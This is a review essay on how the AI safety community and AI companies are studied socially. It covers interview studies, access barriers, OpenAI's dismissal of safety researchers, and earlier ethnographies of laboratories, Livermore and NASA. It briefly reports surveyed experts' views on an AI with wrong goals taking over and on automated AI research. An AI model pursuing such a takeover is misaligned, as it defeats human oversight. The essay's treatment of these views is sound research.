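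Ahmed and colleagues also argue that the community's influence will last because its members have spread through technology companies, universities and policy organizations. The FTX Future Fund dissolved when Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt in 2022, and Ahmed asked the co-authors why the study would matter if the community were gone a year later. The community grew instead, which its members' positions can partly explain. But AI also improved a great deal, and Ahmed told Overthink that the release of ChatGPT had made many skeptics on the fringes of the community worry about AI. The study can't separate the effects of organized recruitment from those of the technology.

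Ahmed and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to evaluate claims about AI risk must understand a culture that combines moral convictions with claims to knowledge. This is the most contestable step in their argument, because how a belief spread doesn't settle whether it is true, and a close-knit, well-funded group may be right. Understanding the culture is more useful for finding where mistakes could go unnoticed, for example where the same circle of people funds, writes and reviews the research.

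*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* reports that in a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite one could be as high as 28%. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations substantively. One person did all the coding. The pilot also has no comparison group of mainstream AI papers, so we can't tell whether alignment research is worse in this respect than mainstream AI research.

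### How others have received the paper

When a reader linked to the paper on one of the community's forums, the few comments were about its long paragraphs and how hard it was to find the main point. But insiders have made some of the same criticisms as the paper. McLean's interviewees listed insularity, a lack of independent thought and too much reliance on theoretical argument among the community's mistakes.

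Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on advanced AI. Researchers, funders and company staff in London and the San Francisco Bay Area often live together or date each other. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, ignore mainstream venues and reinvent existing methods.

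Transformer also gives reasons for the separation that Ahmed and colleagues play down. Most academics long dismissed alignment as a fringe subject, and government funders showed little interest, so researchers turned to private donors. Conferences take months to publish a paper in a field where a few months matter. Safety researchers also aren't alone in skipping peer review, since people throughout machine learning now post papers before review.

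*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* analyzed the links among more than 6,000 papers and found that AI ethics researchers, like safety researchers, mostly collaborate within their own field. Ahmed's paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* whose contributors reviewed each other's work. The editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that earlier reviewers had often found the papers too negative or too general about people, and that they wanted a more supportive process. Anyone who distrusts research reviewed by a like-minded circle has the same reason to be cautious about Ahmed's paper.

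*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), a later critique, extends Ahmed and colleagues' picture of AI safety as an insular epistemic community to a much larger group. It examines 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences, which a language model sorted by title and abstract. Safety research grew from 0.5% of the papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics research. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 94% relied on automated metrics and eight mentioned race.

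These figures are good evidence about which harms safety papers at major conferences address, but weaker evidence about the community that Ahmed and colleagues described, which did much of its work on forums and outside universities. Someone who publishes a paper on securing language models may have no connection to effective altruism. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, show that even researchers have not settled what counts as AI safety. The simplest definition covers any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which would include most work on bias, but safety researchers and organizations often talk about their field in ways that don't fit this definition.

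### Seventeen interviews from 2023 and 2024

For a study by FAR AI, a nonprofit in the AI safety community, McLean gathered the views of 17 experts in that community between March 2023 and February 2024. McLean asked them what the first human-level AI would look like, whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and which mistakes the community had made. McLean also asked them to imagine that the community had prevented a catastrophe and to explain how. A few participants thought the community already spent too much time on such questions.

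Seven respondents expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, with some changes, and four expected something quite different. Seven accepted, at least in part, the story in which an AI with the wrong goals takes over, while two explicitly rejected it. These are minimum counts because McLean didn't raise every topic with every person. Respondents put most hope in technical solutions, a safety mindset among AI researchers, regulation and a basic science of AI.

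McLean's interviewees disagreed most about the community's mistakes. Some blamed it for supporting the leading AI companies and so speeding up a race. Some regretted its calls for a pause in AI development, and others its past neglect of policy. Many criticized the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an influential organization that Yudkowsky founded, but no one there was available for an interview, so McLean reports the criticism without much of a reply.

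### Company researchers and academics

Field and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 people about AI systems that do AI research. If each generation of such systems built a better one, progress might become very fast, a scenario known as an intelligence explosion. Twenty participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The two most common worries were that it would amplify every other risk (18 transcripts) and that people and institutions wouldn't keep up (17 transcripts).

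Seventeen participants expected roughly that AI would first become very good at coding and then take over more and more research. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out experiments and having good ideas for them, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Participants were divided on "red lines", fixed limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. One objection was that a limit precise enough to enforce, such as a test score, might no longer match the danger it was meant to capture.

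Field and colleagues describe an "epistemic divide" between companies and universities. The seven researchers at frontier AI developers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs. All seven said their colleagues regularly discussed the subject and their companies encouraged this. Academics had often given it little thought, and one PhD student said anyone who raised it at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

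The divide is smaller on risk than on feasibility. Twenty of the 25 participants, including at least four of the nine academics, ranked automated AI research among the most severe risks.

Participants explained the divide in several ways. Company researchers had watched AI improve from the inside and had seen earlier objections turn out to be wrong. People who already believed in rapid progress were more likely to leave universities for these companies. Companies also depend on investors, who reward bold claims, whereas academics depend on reviewers, who reward criticism. How much weight company researchers' views deserve depends on which of these explanations are correct, and the interviews can't settle that. The four people who had left frontier developers had mixed views. This might suggest that working there affects people's opinions, but four people are too few to show it, and some may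 have left because they disagreed.

The paper's abstract is less reliable than its results section. According to the abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable systems for internal use. According to the results section, 20 participants answered clearly, of whom half expected this, a fifth expected public release, and the rest gave conditional answers. The abstract also lists concentration of power among the most frequent concerns, but it appears in only six transcripts.

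### Why technical researchers seldom study people

*Studying People to Study AI* examines why a field that aims to protect people so rarely collects data from them through experiments, surveys, interviews or fieldwork. It draws on a survey of 93 people in AI safety and ethics and interviews with 17, recruited mainly through a 2026 conference that people from both fields attend. Respondents in every discipline valued such research more than they practiced it. Lack of time was the biggest barrier, followed by lack of money. One interviewee had to abandon a study that would have cost $300,000, while another put the cost of computational work at under $1,000 a paper.

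Technical researchers valued research with people moderately less than researchers who study AI in its social setting. For four imagined risks, participants compared methods that involve people, such as testing a safeguard with users, with automated methods, such as building an automated test. For a serious, present-day risk, researchers who study AI in its social setting rated the methods involving people 0.74 points higher on average than the automated ones. The estimated preference among technical researchers was 0.32 points smaller, at 0.42. The preference also shrank by 0.38 points for minor risks and 0.33 for distant ones. Adding these estimates together suggests that technical researchers lean towards automated methods only when a risk is both minor and distant.

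Some of their reasons for avoiding studies with people were sound. Interviewees had seen badly controlled experiments and poor measures of ideas such as trust, and developers may update a model before a study of it is finished. Other reasons came from unfamiliarity or concern for status. One technical researcher thought qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers. A woman in a theoretical group avoided studies with people because she feared that colleagues would see them as women's work. Several junior researchers had supervisors who opposed such studies or saw no value in them. One interviewee defended small samples, saying that "you can still learn a lot from 10 people" if the questions are good.

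The research team warns against "human-washing", or adding a few human participants to make a study look valid. The people who agreed to interviews were probably more interested in human research than their colleagues, and only one of the 17 worked in industry. The study therefore provides little information about how safety teams at AI companies choose their methods.

### What outsiders and insiders ask

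Outsiders such as Ahmed and colleagues ask who pays for AI safety research, how people enter the field and whose views it excludes, while insiders rarely ask about money or recruitment, perhaps because both seem ordinary to them. A program that trains alignment researchers funded Field and colleagues' study. That program is part of the field-building that Ahmed and colleagues describe, and ten of the study's 25 participants came through referrals or professional contacts, including some made in the program. Some people also appear in several roles. David Krueger was one of McLean's interviewees, co-wrote Field and colleagues' paper and gave Transformer his opinion of the community. Adam Gleave, who founded FAR AI, was interviewed for its study and commented on a draft.

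Insiders are better at finding out what people believe and why. McLean, like Field and colleagues, knew the arguments well enough to ask about particular assumptions, and they found disagreements that a study of the community's shared culture can easily miss. An outsider might attribute a researcher's worry about AI takeover to reading *Superintelligence* as a student, while an interviewer who knows the subject can ask what evidence would change that researcher's mind, as Field and colleagues often did.

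Neither group has asked much about the daily work of safety researchers inside AI companies. Safety researchers may well face some of the obstacles that responsible AI workers describe. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's review of research publications was an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff. Most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look rather than whether it was right. Researchers who expected a paper to be blocked sometimes didn't start the project.

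## Getting access to AI companies

Social scientists have described little of the daily work inside AI companies, partly because the companies decide who may come in and watch. Anthropologists had the same trouble much earlier with banks, film studios and government laboratories. They discuss it as a problem of "studying up", which means doing social research on people and organizations more powerful than the researcher.

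### The case for studying up

The idea goes back to Laura Nader's essay "Up the Anthropologist" (1972). Anthropologists at the time mostly studied colonized peoples, villagers and the poor. Nader asked what they would learn if they also studied the colonizers and the rich. She gave three reasons to do this. Many students were indignant about how large institutions treated people, and Nader thought this would give them energy for research. Theories would also improve, because a researcher who knows only poor tenants may blame their debts on their habits and overlook the banks that won't lend in their district. Finally, citizens of a democracy need to know how powerful organizations work to have any control over them.

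Nader expected colleagues to object that powerful people are busy, scattered and unwilling to be studied, and that they may retaliate. She replied that anthropologists had won the trust of suspicious communities before, and that they could use interviews and documents where they couldn't live among the people they studied. Some of the pessimism about access may be specific to the United States. According to *Elite Ethnography*, which compares French and American research, many American ethnographers assume that elites are hard to reach, while in France Michel Pinçon and Monique Pinçon-Charlot became well known for studying them.

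The anthropologist Nick Seaver made a similar case for studying people who build technology. Ethnographers had shown that users are more complicated than one might think. In a passage quoted in Experientia's *Observing the technologists*, Seaver argued that ethnographers could show the same about designers, including their ideas about users.

### Ways around a closed door

A company can keep a researcher out more easily than a village can. Souleles (2018), in *How to Study People Who Do Not Want to be Studied*, gives an unusually frank account of failing to get in. He called or emailed 100 private equity firms, which buy companies with other people's money and large loans and later try to sell them at a profit, hoping to observe their work. Some said they were winding down a fund or had a policy against research, and most never replied. Two showed interest for a while and then stopped replying.

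Published advice didn't help Souleles much, because earlier anthropologists of finance had often relied on a lucky introduction. A family friend helped Caitlin Zaloom find work as a runner on the Chicago Board of Trade. Melissa Fisher had breakfast with two well-connected women who listed about 20 others for her to contact, and nearly all of them agreed to take part. Souleles knew nobody like that. In his second year he stopped writing to firms through their official channels and instead went to industry conferences and followed investors on social media. By the end he had attended 16 events and recorded 103 interviews with 83 people in finance.

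The anthropologist Sherry Ortner had used much the same approach in Hollywood and called it interface ethnography. The researcher meets people at events where a closed group presents itself to the public, such as festivals, panels and trade conferences. Souleles points out that this reaches a wider range of people than snowball sampling. At conferences, he met investors and the many professionals who make a living from their deals.

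Hugh Gusterson studied a nuclear weapons laboratory whose staff he could not legally watch at work. Anthropologists traditionally rely on participant observation, which means living or working with a group for a long time. In 1997, Gusterson proposed replacing this with a broader approach, "polymorphous engagement". The researcher meets people in many different places, sometimes only online, and combines interviews with newspapers, official documents and social events outside the workplace. Ahmed and colleagues' study of AI safety, which covers forums, forecasts, papers and prize competitions, resembles this kind of research but involves much less face-to-face contact.

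Researchers have also recruited interviewees through AI conferences. Field and colleagues found eight of their 25 participants through workshops at NeurIPS and ICLR, two large machine learning conferences, and another seven by searching the literature for people who had written about AI systems that improve AI. But at a conference, researchers mainly learn what companies are willing to present. A speaker may describe a new safety test in detail and not mention the meeting where managers decided whether to delay a product because of it. Researchers therefore need follow-up interviews, although these also depend on what people choose to tell them.

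Seaver spent much of his fieldwork on music recommendation systems in meetings, at conferences and at a desk in an office. He found much of it boring, but the boredom made him notice details. Engineers giving talks used musicians to illustrate how their systems worked, with Britney Spears at one end of a graph and Finnish black metal at the other, and their choices showed how they thought music varied. He also asked interviewees to explain basic techniques he already understood because, as he told Social Science Space in *Nick Seaver on Dissecting the Algorithmic Organism* (2018), people use comparisons when they teach. Engineers compared their work to gardening, plumbing, architecture and policing. An engineer who thinks of the job as policing may well make different choices from one who thinks of it as gardening.

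In "Algorithms as culture" (2017), Seaver also treats secrecy as something to study. He advises researchers to record how people let them in or keep them out, since these dealings are part of how the organization works. If an engineer agrees to an interview and a company lawyer then cancels it, the researcher has learned who controls information there. Coders also told Seaver that they worked on small pieces of large systems and felt little connection to the whole, so even a researcher inside the company might not find anyone who could explain the entire system.

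A company's refusal is informative only if it is specific. A letter from the legal department that gives reasons is good evidence about the company, but an unanswered email may only mean that someone was busy. Most of the 100 firms Souleles approached gave him no answer specific enough to interpret.

### Studying up or studying sideways

Researchers who study AI workers often have a similar education to them, although the term "studying up" suggests that the two groups live in different worlds. Of Ali and colleagues' 25 participants, 24 had graduate degrees, and one of the paper's authors worked at Google. An anthropologist who had studied Michael Bloomberg's administration in New York raised the general problem that researchers share part of their culture, politics and economic position with some of the elites they study (*Some final thoughts on studying…up? over? sideways?*, Savage Minds,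 2011).

Ortner calls research among such near-equals "studying sideways", and it can make access easier. A media scholar writing in Flow (2016) describes a contact who offered to vouch for the scholar at Disney. The company's head of publicity agreed to an interview four minutes after receiving the request. But publicity departments exist to talk to outsiders, and agreeing to a phone call is much easier than letting someone sit in on meetings for six months. An executive at one of the two firms that showed interest in Souleles's project was a former journalist who sympathized with his work. They spoke on the phone several times, but the firm still didn't let him in.

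Researchers and the company staff they interview can also differ in power, even when they have similar education. *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* (Kirkham, 2022) lists the ways in which academics in that field depend on large technology companies, which fund research, supply data, sponsor conferences, send staff to review papers and hire many of the doctoral students. A student who interviews staff at a company may later apply for a job there. Kirkham argues from these incentives that the dependence probably discourages criticism. He does not measure the effect, but it is a plausible reason to read gentle findings about the companies with some care.

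Anthropologists depend less on these companies for jobs, but Seaver noticed that engineers have far more prestige and can impose their definitions of technical terms, and even of words such as "culture" and "taste". When anthropologists use "algorithm" as loosely as engineers sometimes do, people can take it as proof that they don't understand the subject. "Studying sideways" therefore describes research on many individual practitioners fairly well, but research on their employers is still "studying up".

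### How often people refuse

For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners how attackers might manipulate or steal their AI systems. The researchers first approached two large multinational companies, and both refused after internal risk assessments. The table compares the team's experience with that of other researchers.

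| Study | Whom the researchers approached | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | More than 150 professionals | 25 interviews |
| Field and colleagues | 182 AI researchers | 25 interviews |
| Bieringer and colleagues | 2 multinational companies | Both refused |
| Souleles | 100 private equity firms | None let him observe |

About one in six or seven people agreed to an interview, but none of the organizations in the table agreed to take part. The comparison is rough because the researchers asked for different things, and two companies are too few to generalize from. Still, it fits Souleles's experience that individuals may talk to a researcher even when firms like theirs have refused. An employee can agree to a 40-minute video call without consulting anyone, but needs other people's agreement to bring a stranger into a team's meetings.

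Low response rates matter most if the people who refuse differ from those who agree. Ali and colleagues report that many people declined because of contracts or legal advice, so their sample may overrepresent former employees and people from companies with relaxed rules. Staff at the most secretive companies could have quite different experiences that this study wouldn't capture.

### The barriers one by one

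A gatekeeper is a person or department that can grant or refuse access. In a small company this may be the founder, whom a researcher can persuade directly. In a large company, the request goes to people who have never met the researcher and have little to gain from agreeing. Bieringer and colleagues turned to European start-ups for this reason and recruited 15 people, all from companies with fewer than 200 employees. Most participants did not adequately understand how to secure their AI systems, but this may not be true at multinationals, which can afford specialists.

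Many of the people who turned Ali and colleagues down mentioned a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids revealing specified information. An NDA that protects unreleased products wouldn't necessarily stop a fairness specialist from describing how managers respond to advice. But employees may not know exactly what their NDA covers, so saying nothing is safest for them.

Some employees who asked for advice got little encouragement. People told Ali and colleagues that their company's legal team had raised concerns about intellectual property. Lawyers have reason to be cautious, because the company loses if an employee reveals something valuable and gains hardly anything from a study that hides its name.

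Lawyers also have to protect trade secrets, which in AI might include training data, the design of an unreleased model or the results of failed experiments. American law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret, so a company risks losing that protection if it lets outsiders read whatever they like. Ethical questions often involve these secrets. For example, someone who explains why a safety review delayed a product may have to describe the product.

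Security gives companies another good reason to refuse. Bieringer and colleagues in effect asked people where their systems were weak, and found evidence that fraudsters were already attacking some AI systems. An ethnographer in a company that trains advanced models might overhear far more dangerous information. Colleagues and customers also have a right to privacy, and they haven't agreed to take part just because one manager has. These concerns justify limits on where a visitor may go and what they may record, but they don't justify refusing every interview about workplace incentives.

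Lack of time is harder to assess. Ali and colleagues don't list it among the reasons people gave, but it may explain many of the unanswered messages. An interview takes about an hour or less, while an ethnographer needs a team's patience for months. Bieringer and colleagues gave each participant a 20-euro voucher, which probably wouldn't influence a well-paid engineer much.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

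Employees may also fear for their jobs. In October 2026, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information. It denied firing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out.

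The three researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. According to Korbak, the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, even though talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, all three said they worried that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had made staff less willing to disagree openly about safety.

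Outsiders can't tell from these statements which account is right. METR also isn't a social science team, and nobody lost a job for giving a research interview. Still, the dismissals could make employees more cautious about interview requests, whichever account is right. Korbak had a professional reason to talk to outsiders, and most interviewees don't. The effect on research is still a guess, but someone could test it by repeating Field and colleagues' study, which took place before the dismissals. A much lower response from OpenAI than from its competitors would suggest that its staff had become more afraid to talk.

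### What researchers give up to get in

Researchers who gain access usually accept conditions that affect what they can publish. The mildest is quote approval, where participants check their own words before publication. Field and colleagues offered this to everyone they interviewed. It catches mistakes and lets participants remove details that would identify them. But participants can also remove the most revealing sentence of an interview, and readers can't tell that it was cut.

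A company may instead ask to preview the whole paper to check for confidential information. This is reasonable if the company can remove only trade secrets and has a deadline for doing so. Without such limits, a review can delay publication for months or turn into a negotiation about the company's image. Researchers may also leave out criticism before anyone asks them to. OpenAI's own staff reportedly do this when they expect the company to block a paper.

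Signing an NDA can give a researcher access to meetings and documents that an interviewer wouldn't see, but the researcher may then have to leave out facts that readers need to judge the conclusions. If an ethnographer writes that a team released a model despite a serious warning, but can't say what the warning was about, readers have to trust the ethnographer's opinion that it was serious, and other researchers can't check it.

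Most studies also hide the company's name. This protects employees, but it prevents readers from comparing companies or asking a particular one to explain itself. Hiding the name isn't always necessary. The sociologist Shamus Khan studied the elite boarding school he had attended as a teenager, and the school let him use its real name. He had returned as a member of the faculty, which gave him access few researchers have. Others take a job at the company they study, and Sedgwick discusses the problems with this arrangement in *Complicit Positioning*.

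A condition such as quote approval can be fair when it protects a junior engineer who might be fired, but too generous when it is given to a communications department, where it mainly protects the company's reputation. Anthropologists developed many of their ethical rules for research on people with little power. *How to think about people who don't want to be studied*, a sequel to Souleles's article, argues that research on powerful people raises ethical problems of its own. A sensible compromise would give individuals control over details that identify them, and give companies a say only over secrets they can specify.

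Even a generous company can influence research by choosing whom to admit. Kirkham points out that companies give favored academics data, software and expertise, and can withdraw them at any time. He proposes that an independent body decide which qualified academics get access, with safeguards for trade secrets and data security. He also wants freedom-of-information laws to cover large technology companies, and journals and conferences to reject papers that rely on access other researchers can't get.

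The independent body is the most promising of these ideas because researchers would no longer need to please the company. However, it would suit research on data and systems better than ethnography, because a law can force a company to hand over documents but can't make employees speak openly in front of a visitor. Kirkham's rule for journals could do harm. About 20% of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed have authors with industry affiliations, and some of these studies probably relied on access that outsiders couldn't get. If journals rejected all of them, we would know less about these companies, at least until outsiders could produce replacements.

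### Frontier AI developers

No outside social scientist appears to have published fieldwork carried out inside OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind in 2025 or 2026. Field and colleagues came fairly close by interviewing seven employees of frontier developers about their views on automated AI research and how their colleagues discussed it. But they approached researchers individually, through papers, workshops and personal contacts, and couldn't watch a team decide whether a model was safe enough to release.

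Access to AI companies may become more valuable as it becomes harder to get. One participant in Field and colleagues' study said it would be a major risk if companies kept their most capable models for internal use, "because there's just less information". Outsiders can test public models themselves, but they depend on a company and its staff for information about models it never releases.

Some researchers may already be inside AI companies but not have published yet. Fieldwork is slow, and a company's review could delay publication further. Souleles finished his research on private equity in September 2014 and published his account of how he got access in 2018. An ethnographer who entered an AI company in 2025 might not publish before 2029, and by then the models and perhaps half the team would have changed.

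## Ethnographies of engineering firms and weapons laboratories as models

Outsiders have published little research from inside frontier AI developers, so the best guides to what fieldwork there might find are older studies of other technical workplaces. Five are especially useful. One researcher worked inside a biology laboratory, another inside AI laboratories, and a third inside a technology company. A fourth studied a nuclear weapons laboratory but could go no further than its cafeteria, and the fifth used documents to reconstruct decisions at NASA.

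### Two years in a biology laboratory

In October 1975, the French philosopher Bruno Latour arrived at the Salk Institute, a biology research center in San Diego, knowing almost no science and speaking poor English. Roger Guillemin, who ran one of its laboratories, had invited him, and he stayed nearly two years. Latour wrote *Laboratory Life* (1979) with the English sociologist Steve Woolgar. In the book's introduction, Jonas Salk, the institute's founder, recalls that Latour's approach was to become part of a laboratory and follow its daily work closely.

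Latour and Woolgar were more interested in routine than in breakthroughs. In a passage quoted in Havstad's *Forty Years After Laboratory Life*, they argue that many aspects of science depend on "the routinely occurring minutiae of scientific activity". Latour watched staff turn samples into readings, readings into graphs and graphs into papers. A new claim came with qualifications about who had found it and how, and it became a fact as other scientists stopped repeating those qualifications. A scientist describing a discovery in an interview would probably leave out most of these small steps.

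Companies are harder for ethnographers to enter than research institutes. In *Institutional Obstacles to Ethnographic Observation in Engineering Industry*, Stevens and Vinson (2016) suggest that natural scientists accept observers because they share a belief in basic research. Their own team wanted to watch newly hired engineers at work and offered to sign any non-disclosure agreement. From the 39 firms that they contacted or that showed interest, they confirmed only three engineers as participants, although new engineers were almost always willing to give interviews outside work. Some firms had good reasons to refuse, such as biohazards, but Stevens and Vinson were struck by how completely these organizations saw themselves as businesses. Frontier AI developers employ many former academics, some of whom might welcome an ethnographer like Latour, but the company would still decide whether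 to grant access.

### What the builders of expert systems left out

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe studied AI laboratories for several years from the late 1980s. The labs were building expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to tasks such as diagnosing a disease. Forsythe had known the field since childhood because both her parents were computer scientists. Her collected essays include a chapter on doing research in her parents' field, according to the contents list from De Gruyter Brill.

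In *The Construction of Work in Artificial Intelligence*, Forsythe identifies "systematic deletions" in how people building AI systems described their work. They talked about solving problems and writing code, but left out much of what she saw them do, such as attending meetings and answering messages. An interviewer who hadn't spent time in the laboratory would have had no reason to notice the omission.

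She connected this habit to a fault in the software. Builders obtained a specialist's knowledge mainly through interviews, and their procedures were selective too. The finished systems tended to "fall off the knowledge cliff", working well on a narrow range of problems and failing abruptly outside it. The builders considered this a purely technical problem. Forsythe thought their unspoken assumptions also contributed, which is plausible but hard to prove, since a program with a limited set of rules may fail for technical reasons as well. James Fleck responded to her in "Knowing Engineers?", which her editors included in the collection *Studying Those Who Study Us*.

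### How a technology company produced commitment

For his 1987 thesis at MIT's business school, Gideon Kunda spent about a year doing fieldwork in the engineering division of a large American technology company he called "Tech". He observed everyday interactions and company rituals, interviewed staff at length and collected internal documents, according to Temple University Press' page on *Engineering Culture*, the book based on the thesis.

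Tech had grown from a few hundred employees to tens of thousands, and its managers wanted newcomers to share the founders' faith in hard work, sacrifice and the company. Talking About Organizations' *Engineered Culture and Normative Control* lists methods they used, such as internal publications, carefully staged messages from leaders and trained experts on the company's culture. Kunda calls this normative control, directing people through their beliefs and feelings instead of through orders. Tech praised autonomy but rewarded engineers who used it to work harder, which sometimes did great harm to their private lives.

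Many employees knew what management was doing. In an assessment quoted by the publisher, the sociologist W. Richard Scott says these pressures affected them even though they often felt manipulated and distanced themselves from the official ideology. Someone who only interviewed the engineers might have heard the official story from one and jokes about it from another. Kunda also attended the rituals, so he could see that people who made the jokes still took part.

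Kunda later placed *Engineering Culture* between writers who repeated managers' claims that corporate culture helped employees fulfil themselves and writers who saw it as a tyrannical attempt to control employees' minds. People make much the same two claims about the missions of AI companies, so his method would be useful for studying them.

### Studying Livermore from outside

Hugh Gusterson had campaigned against nuclear weapons in San Francisco. He then debated a scientist from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of two American laboratories that designed the weapons, and was impressed. *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture*, from MIT News, recounts that the scientist passionately believed his work was important and honorable. In 1987 Gusterson, by then a graduate student, moved to Livermore, California, to find out how people came to believe this.

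Gusterson had no security clearance, so he couldn't follow anyone to work. He knew one person in town, the son of a weapons scientist. In a talk that The Singju Post transcribed, Gusterson said that the father spent three hours telling him his life story and promised to call the next day with the names of five colleagues. Those five suggested others, and he soon had dozens of scientists willing to talk. Over a couple of years he also lived in three homes with people who worked at the laboratory. Dreifus's interview with him, *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists* (2002), adds that he spent time in churches, in bars and with a singles group, and always told people who he was. He spent two and a half years on this research, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997). He later called this kind of approach polymorphous engagement.

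Hugh Gusterson's *Nuclear Rites* (1996) contradicts the idea that weapons scientists avoid thinking about ethics. Many of the scientists he studied were active Christians, and some were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War. Most had concluded that nuclear weapons prevented war by deterring an attack, and that building them would keep them from being used. Gusterson needed much longer to understand how recruits came to find this argument obvious than to learn the argument itself.

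Yee (1998), reviewing *Nuclear Rites*, says that Gusterson treats getting a security clearance at the weapons laboratory as a rite of passage. After that, employees couldn't discuss their work in detail even with their families. Nuclear tests taught younger designers their craft and gave them a sense of control over the weapons. In an essay for the Institute for Advanced Study, *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, Gusterson writes that the tests also established whose judgement colleagues would trust, so that "people were tested as much as weapons".

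The same essay describes how views on weapons testing changed at Livermore. In the late 1980s the laboratory insisted that nobody could be sure aging weapons worked without exploding some of them. Ray Kidder, a veteran designer, was the only person there who disagreed in public. In May 1993 the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, invited the directors of the weapons laboratories to argue for more tests against Kidder and two other physicists. On the second afternoon, one director said that the laboratories could keep the weapons reliable without tests if they received the same resources. Within a decade, Livermore's staff had largely come to accept that testing was not necessary.

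Gusterson interviewed ten people who had been at that meeting. Their accounts differ, but they all agree that it went badly for the directors. His research is limited because he couldn't watch designers at work and met many of his participants through referrals. But his long stay and later visits let him compare what people said before and after the change, which a single round of interviews wouldn't have allowed.

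### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its seven astronauts. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because its rubber-like seals, called O-rings, had failed. A presidential commission found that managers under pressure to keep to the schedule had launched despite engineers' objections and had broken safety rules.

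The sociologist Diane Vaughan chose to study the Challenger disaster because it seemed a perfect example of misconduct by an organization not run for profit. As Vaughan (2004) recounts in *Theorizing disaster*, she planned a single chapter and finished ten years later with a 500-page book, *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). By then she had concluded that the disaster was the result of a mistake rather than misconduct.

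Vaughan calls her method historical ethnography, which means using documents written before an event to work out how people understood their situation at the time. The National Archives held more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. She used freedom-of-information law to get NASA's risk assessments for every shuttle launch, and interviewed key engineers and managers herself, many of them repeatedly.

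In the thirteenth month she checked three supposed rule violations and found that the managers had followed NASA's rules. The commission had misunderstood the agency's language. For example, when a manager "waived" a launch constraint, commission members thought he had ignored a safety rule, but at NASA a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception after an extra review. An engineer's warning of "catastrophe" also sounded less dramatic to colleagues, because that was the official category for what would happen if any of more than 700 shuttle parts failed.

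Vaughan named the process she found the normalization of deviance. In *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (1997), she defines it as official decisions in which people reinterpret something they first saw as a sign of danger as acceptable and normal. At NASA, the sequence had five steps:

1. After a flight, engineers found damage to the O-rings and saw it as a possible danger.
2. They officially acknowledged that the risk had increased.
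3. They analyzed the damage.
4. They concluded that the risk was acceptable, usually because a second ring would hold if the first one failed.
5. The shuttle flew again.

When the shuttle returned safely, the decision became a precedent for the next one. The first acceptance of damage mattered most, because the engineers had expected none. Each later decision allowed only slightly more than the one before, and nobody noticed how far the limit had moved.

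Warning signs looked less clear at the time than they did afterwards. Some were mixed, as when engineers fixed a problem and several flights then came back undamaged. Others were weak. In January 1985, a launch after three unusually cold nights produced the worst damage yet, but engineers had no proof that cold was the cause and didn't expect such weather again. By mid-1985 damage was occurring on every flight and had become routine, and it even reassured the engineers because they had predicted it.

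Vaughan gives three reasons why this continued for years. Decision by decision, the engineers and managers who assessed the boosters built up a shared belief that the boosters were safe. They also worked in a profession that treats compromises between safety, cost and schedule as normal. Finally, NASA's structure hid how serious the problem was, although many people knew about the damage. Engineers could argue all day at the lowest level of review, but the discussion was down to two pages and ten minutes by the time it reached the top level.

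Vaughan needed the documents because everyone she interviewed already knew how the launch had ended. These records showed that the engineers who objected the night before the launch had themselves repeatedly recommended flying with damaged rings. Someone who only interviewed them after the disaster could easily have missed this.

### Four similarities to frontier AI developers

Vaughan recommends explaining each organization separately before comparing it with another, so that a theory from one case doesn't determine what researchers see in the next. When she applied her findings to the US Forest Service, she listed differences as well as similarities. Unlike the managers who launched Challenger, for example, firefighters risk their own lives. Researchers who compare Livermore or NASA with an AI developer also need to explain each organization separately and list the differences.

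Livermore and AI companies both keep secrets, but their rules have different sources. At Livermore the state classified information and decided who could see it. AI companies rely mainly on contracts and trade-secret law, and their researchers also publish papers and speak at conferences. Gusterson's experience suggests that even strict secrecy about technical work leaves people free to discuss their careers, beliefs and worries. An AI company's contract may be less clear than a classification rule about whether employees can discuss these subjects.

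It is less certain that staff at AI developers share a moral mission. Some argue that someone will build very powerful AI, so it had better be people who take the dangers seriously, which resembles the argument for deterrence. Ahmed and colleagues' work on AI safety shows where some employees may have learned this argument. But a large developer also employs salespeople, lawyers and engineers who may have joined for the pay or the research. Gusterson found similar motives at Livermore, where scientists liked the generous funding and the freedom from a university's grant proposals and tenure decisions. Researchers therefore need to find out how widely staff share the mission.

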